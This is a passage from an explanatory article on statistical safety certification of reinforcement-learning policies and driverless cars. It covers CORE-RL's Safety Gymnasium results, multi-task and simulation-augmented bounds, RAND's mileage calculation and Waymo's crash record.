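The researchers, at IIT Madras and Ericsson, acted as both vendor and buyer. They trained policies with PPO, TRPO (a similar method that limits how far each update can move the policy), and "Lagrangian" versions of both, which add a penalty for safety cost and adjust its size during training. They trained each algorithm on three tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety problems. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot must run without breaking a speed limit. In Point Goal and Car Goal, a simple robot or a car must reach a goal while avoiding hazards.

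A run fails if the policy misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds 100. A policy passes if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%, at 90% confidence. The researchers ran each policy 10,000 times per test condition and divided δ among the conditions so that all the bounds in a set hold simultaneously. The table gives the observed failure rates when no noise was added, with the upper bounds in brackets.

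| Algorithm | Ant | Point Goal | Car Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% (99.3%) | 10.6% (11.3%) | 19.5% (20.4%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.9% (81.8%) | 7.8% (8.4%) | 13.7% (14.5%) |
| TRPO | 99.9% (99.9%) | 12.3% (13.1%) | 19.7% (20.6%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% (1.0%) | 2.9% (3.3%) | 4.6% (5.1%) |

With 10,000 runs, every bound was within one percentage point of the observed rate. Two of the 12 policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. Five would have passed if the test had counted only safety violations. For instance, PPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal exceeded the cost limit in 2.0% of runs but missed its goal in 5.8%.

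The verdicts also depend heavily on the cost limit. The Lagrangian algorithms trained their policies to keep the average cost near 25, so a limit of 100 per run is generous. For TRPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal under small perturbations, the average bound is 3.3% with a limit of 100, 19.9% with 50 and 47.5% with 25. A passing policy may therefore still do something unsafe in a large share of its runs.

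### Why a failure rate of 4.60% does not pass

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for Car Goal failed 460 of 10,000 runs. Its observed failure rate of 4.60% is below the 5% threshold, but its upper bound is 5.10%, so *CORE-RL* rejects the policy.

The policy fails here only because of the correction for multiple conditions. There were nine noise settings, so each bound used a δ of 0.1/9, or about 0.011. A buyer who had planned to test only the noise-free setting could have used the full δ of 0.1. The bound would then be 4.88%, and the policy would pass. Either bound is valid if the buyer chooses it before seeing the results.

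Oddly, the same policy passed when the researchers added random noise to its actions, with failure rates of 4.44% and 4.35%. The noise probably didn't make the car safer. The standard error of each rate is about 0.2 percentage points, and a policy with a true failure probability of 4.6% would pass this test about a third of the time. In another set of nine conditions with small perturbations, the policy passed two. *CORE-RL* uses these results to map the conditions in which a policy is safe to operate, but near the threshold, whether a condition is marked safe depends largely on chance. A pass still carries its guarantee, but a fail doesn't show that the failure probability is above 5%.

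Increasing the number of runs to about 15,500 would have brought the bound down to 5% at the same observed rate. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only when early results show that the policy could still pass, but extending a test this way weakens the guarantee. If a buyer tries the first three plans in the paper's table of minimum sample sizes one after another, a policy that fails just over 5% of the time has about an 18% chance of passing at some point, instead of the intended 10%.

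### Noise and moved obstacles

The researchers next added random noise to the sensor readings, the actions or both, and scaled the noise to the range of each reading or action. The table shows how often the TRPO-Lagrangian policy for Point Goal failed under Gaussian noise.

| Sensor noise | No action noise | 5% action noise | 10% action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 38.9% | 39.7% | 39.6% |
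| 10% | 67.4% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

With sensor noise and action noise both at 10%, a policy that had passed comfortably has an upper bound of 69.2% on its failure rate. Sensor noise causes nearly all of the increase, since action noise alone hardly changes the failure rate. The certificates cover only the tested noise levels, so a buyer whose sensors have 2% noise can't tell from this table whether the policy is acceptable.

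Results on the Ant task show why the test counts missed goals as well as violations. Without sensor noise, the PPO policy exceeded its cost limit in 97.5% of runs. With 5% sensor noise, it never exceeded the limit, presumably because the robot could no longer run fast enough to break the speed limit, but it failed to complete the task in 85.7% of runs. A test that counted only violations would have given the policy a near-perfect score under noise.

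Changing the layout of the Car Goal course also raised failure rates sharply. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate rose from 4.6% to 18.9% with the "mild" changes and to 15.8% with the "hard" ones. For PPO, the mild changes raised it from 19.5% to 90.9%. A bound from 10,000 runs on the original layout is precise, but it would have been far too low for these changed layouts.

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for Point Goal failed only about 3% of the time under "adversarial" perturbations, which are meant to be harmful, at levels of up to 6%. Under random noise at 5%, it failed 38.9% of the time. An effective attack should do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size. Either the attack was weak or the two scales measure different things, so passing the adversarial test is not good evidence of robustness.

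### A reward bound of −274 for a mean of 26

*CORE-RL* also uses Hoeffding's inequality to give a lower bound on each policy's average reward. For PPO on Point Goal with 5% action noise, the average reward was 26.45 and the lower bound was −273.54. This margin of almost exactly 300 seems far too large for 10,000 runs.

The explanation is the range of possible rewards that the calculation assumes. *CORE-RL* doesn't state this range, but the margin reveals it. If the reward of a run lies between a and b, the margin is

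$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}=(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln 90}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.015\,(b-a)$$

because δ is 0.1/9 and N is 10,000. A margin of 300 implies a range of 20,000. In tests with 12 conditions, δ is smaller and the margin is 309.4, which again gives 20,000.

That range may be reasonable for the Ant task, where the TRPO-Lagrangian policy earned 2,863 on average and has a lower bound of 2,563. On Point Goal, the same range makes the bound useless, because a policy that earned nothing would get a bound of −300, almost the same as a policy that earned 26. If the buyer could show that rewards on this task always stay within a range of 100, the margin would shrink to 1.5 and the bound would be about 25. The buyer can't infer that range from the observed rewards, because a very bad run might not have occurred yet.

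### From one policy to an algorithm or a new task

The researchers trained each algorithm once per task, with random seed 0, so the certificates cover only those 12 neural networks. Training TRPO-Lagrangian again with another seed would produce a different network, and the 10,000 runs of the first network don't bound how often the second would fail.

Certifying an algorithm would require many training runs. If 59 networks trained with different seeds all met the requirement, a buyer could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future training runs would meet it too. But each network is judged on a finite number of test runs, so the calculation also has to allow for the chance that some networks are misjudged.

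The two-step method of Schnitzer and colleagues solves the same problem for a single policy that faces many tasks. In their experiments, each task's lower bound on performance is wrong with probability at most 0.0001. The second step allows for a few of these bounds being wrong, and the final statement about new tasks has 99% confidence.

The paper's theorem gives its best result when every run on every sampled task succeeds, and the table shows that result for three of the paper's test sizes.

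| Sampled tasks | Runs per task | Required success rate | Share of new tasks certified to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 91.2% | 80% |
| 100 | 300 | 97.0% | 88% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 93% |

Even if all 200,000 runs succeed, the policy could still do badly on 7% of new tasks, because the runs cover only 200 tasks. For a verifier who cares only about the next run on a new task, one successful run on each of 200 tasks is enough to bound the chance of failure at 2.3%, also with 99% confidence. The larger test is useful when an occasional slip is tolerable but persistently poor performance is not. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a robot moving to a new warehouse.

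The tests covered simulated running and walking robots whose mass and size varied from about 0.37 to 2.7 times the standard values, and two navigation problems. For comparison, the true shares were estimated from 10 million trajectories per environment. The certified shares were never too high, and they were closest to the estimates when the policy was reliable. In a grid world, the bounds were tighter than those from an earlier method that estimates transition probabilities, especially on a larger grid.

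The bounds assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. That distribution can be unknown, but it must be possible to sample from it. The experimenters could do this for the robots because they chose the range of body sizes. A company that sends a robot to customers' warehouses can't, because it has no way to draw its future customers at random.

### Combining simulated and real runs

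Simulated runs are cheap but may be biased, and real runs are unbiased but expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two with a method called SureSim. They run the policy in n real situations and in a simulated copy of each, then in N further simulated situations. If Y is the real score in a situation and f is the simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is

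$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j)$$

The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated scores. For example, if the policy scores 80% in simulation but scores 10 percentage points lower in reality on the matched runs, the estimate is 70%. A confidence interval accounts for the randomness in both terms.

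Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Both policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the method needs only the policies' scores. Each analysis used 60 real runs or sets of runs.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
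|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first case, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Further simulations soon stop helping, because the interval can't be narrower than the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on the real trials. Simulation helps only if the difference between the real and simulated scores, Y − f, varies less than the real score Y. When the real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

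The guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, although the interval is then wider. It does require that the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution, and the experiment met this condition only approximately. The extra simulated objects came from an online collection, which the researchers filtered to remove object types that had no counterpart in the real set.

An interval 16 points wide is useful for comparing average performance, but not for certifying that violations are rare. Suppose a policy fails in one real run out of a thousand, always for a reason the simulator leaves out. No number of simulated runs will reveal these failures. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, the verifier needs about 2,995 real runs, as many as without a simulator. Extra simulations can lower the part of the bound that covers failures the simulator reproduces,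 but only real runs can bound how often the simulator misses a failure.

### How many miles would match the human fatality rate

On public roads, nobody knows the transition probabilities or has a list of the situations a car might meet, so the main direct evidence of safety is the operating record. This record is not evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because commercial driving systems combine components trained in several ways with maps and engineered safeguards. The statistical argument works the same way as for a policy trained only by reinforcement learning, because it treats the whole system as a black box.

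In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as an independent trial, the zero-violation bound gives

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. They also calculated that estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

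"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20% at the same confidence would take about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 400 years to cover the second. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The report concludes that test driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe enough before their release.

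Checking the rate of less severe outcomes takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a policy's injury rate is no higher.

### Waymo's record

The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven almost the distance in the RAND calculation, though while carrying paying passengers rather than testing before release. Its analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares the number of crashes with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

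| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Waymo's record of close to 275 million miles does not establish that its fatality rate is below the human one. RAND's calculation requires a record without deaths, but Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. The human benchmarks also differ, since RAND's covers all American roads and Waymo's leaves out freeways.

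The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injury crashes are far more common. If crashes are independent, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The largest uncertainty is therefore in the comparison with human drivers. Waymo raises the human figure because American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

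The reduction also varies by place and type of crash. It is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. It is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo's rate depends partly on how other people drive.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Police-reportable crashes were 68% less frequent than for human drivers overall, but more frequent in Austin, so an overall rate can hide a local problem. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin through June 2026. This doesn't contradict the study, because the two Austin results cover different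 periods and kinds of crash.

### Why the miles are not independent samples of one policy

A Clopper-Pearson or zero-violation bound applies to repeated runs of a fixed policy under fixed conditions. Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't meet this requirement because the company's software updates change the policy. The oldest miles therefore provide little evidence about a fault introduced by a recent update.

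The driving conditions also change. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the current total was added in the following six months. Over that period, Phoenix's share of the miles fell from 40% to 34%, and the analysis now includes Atlanta. Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, where snow is rare, still account for 89% of the miles. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

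One response is to count only the miles driven by the current software. Waymo's reported total grew by about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If a version is used for one month without a fatal crash, the zero-violation bound on its fatality rate is about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. If monthly updates each restart the count, no version will reach 275 million miles.

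A fleet of this size can check each version's injury-crash rate in a month, or 17 million miles, if the month's traffic and weather are typical. A version with Waymo's average rate would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, whereas human drivers would have about 63. With 11 crashes, the upper bound is about 1.1 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 3.77. For deaths, the operator has to make a plausible assumption that the mileage doesn't prove, either that a new version is about as safe as the earlier ones or that fewer injury crashes mean fewer deaths.

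An incident in November 2026 shows another limit of the record. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

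No one could have predicted this incident from the injury record, because its human benchmark excludes freeways and it counts driving into a closed construction site as a violation only if someone gets hurt. The incident also involved several cars, as one would expect when a fleet runs the same software. If one car misreads a situation, others that meet it probably will too, so their failures are not independent.

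This kind of clustering would widen the interval for injury crashes without changing the conclusion. If crashes came in groups of three, Waymo's 183 crashes would amount to 61 independent events, and the upper end of the interval would rise only from 0.78 to about 0.9 per million miles. Clustering matters much more for a hazard that the fleet has not encountered in millions of miles, because many cars may fail together the first time it appears.
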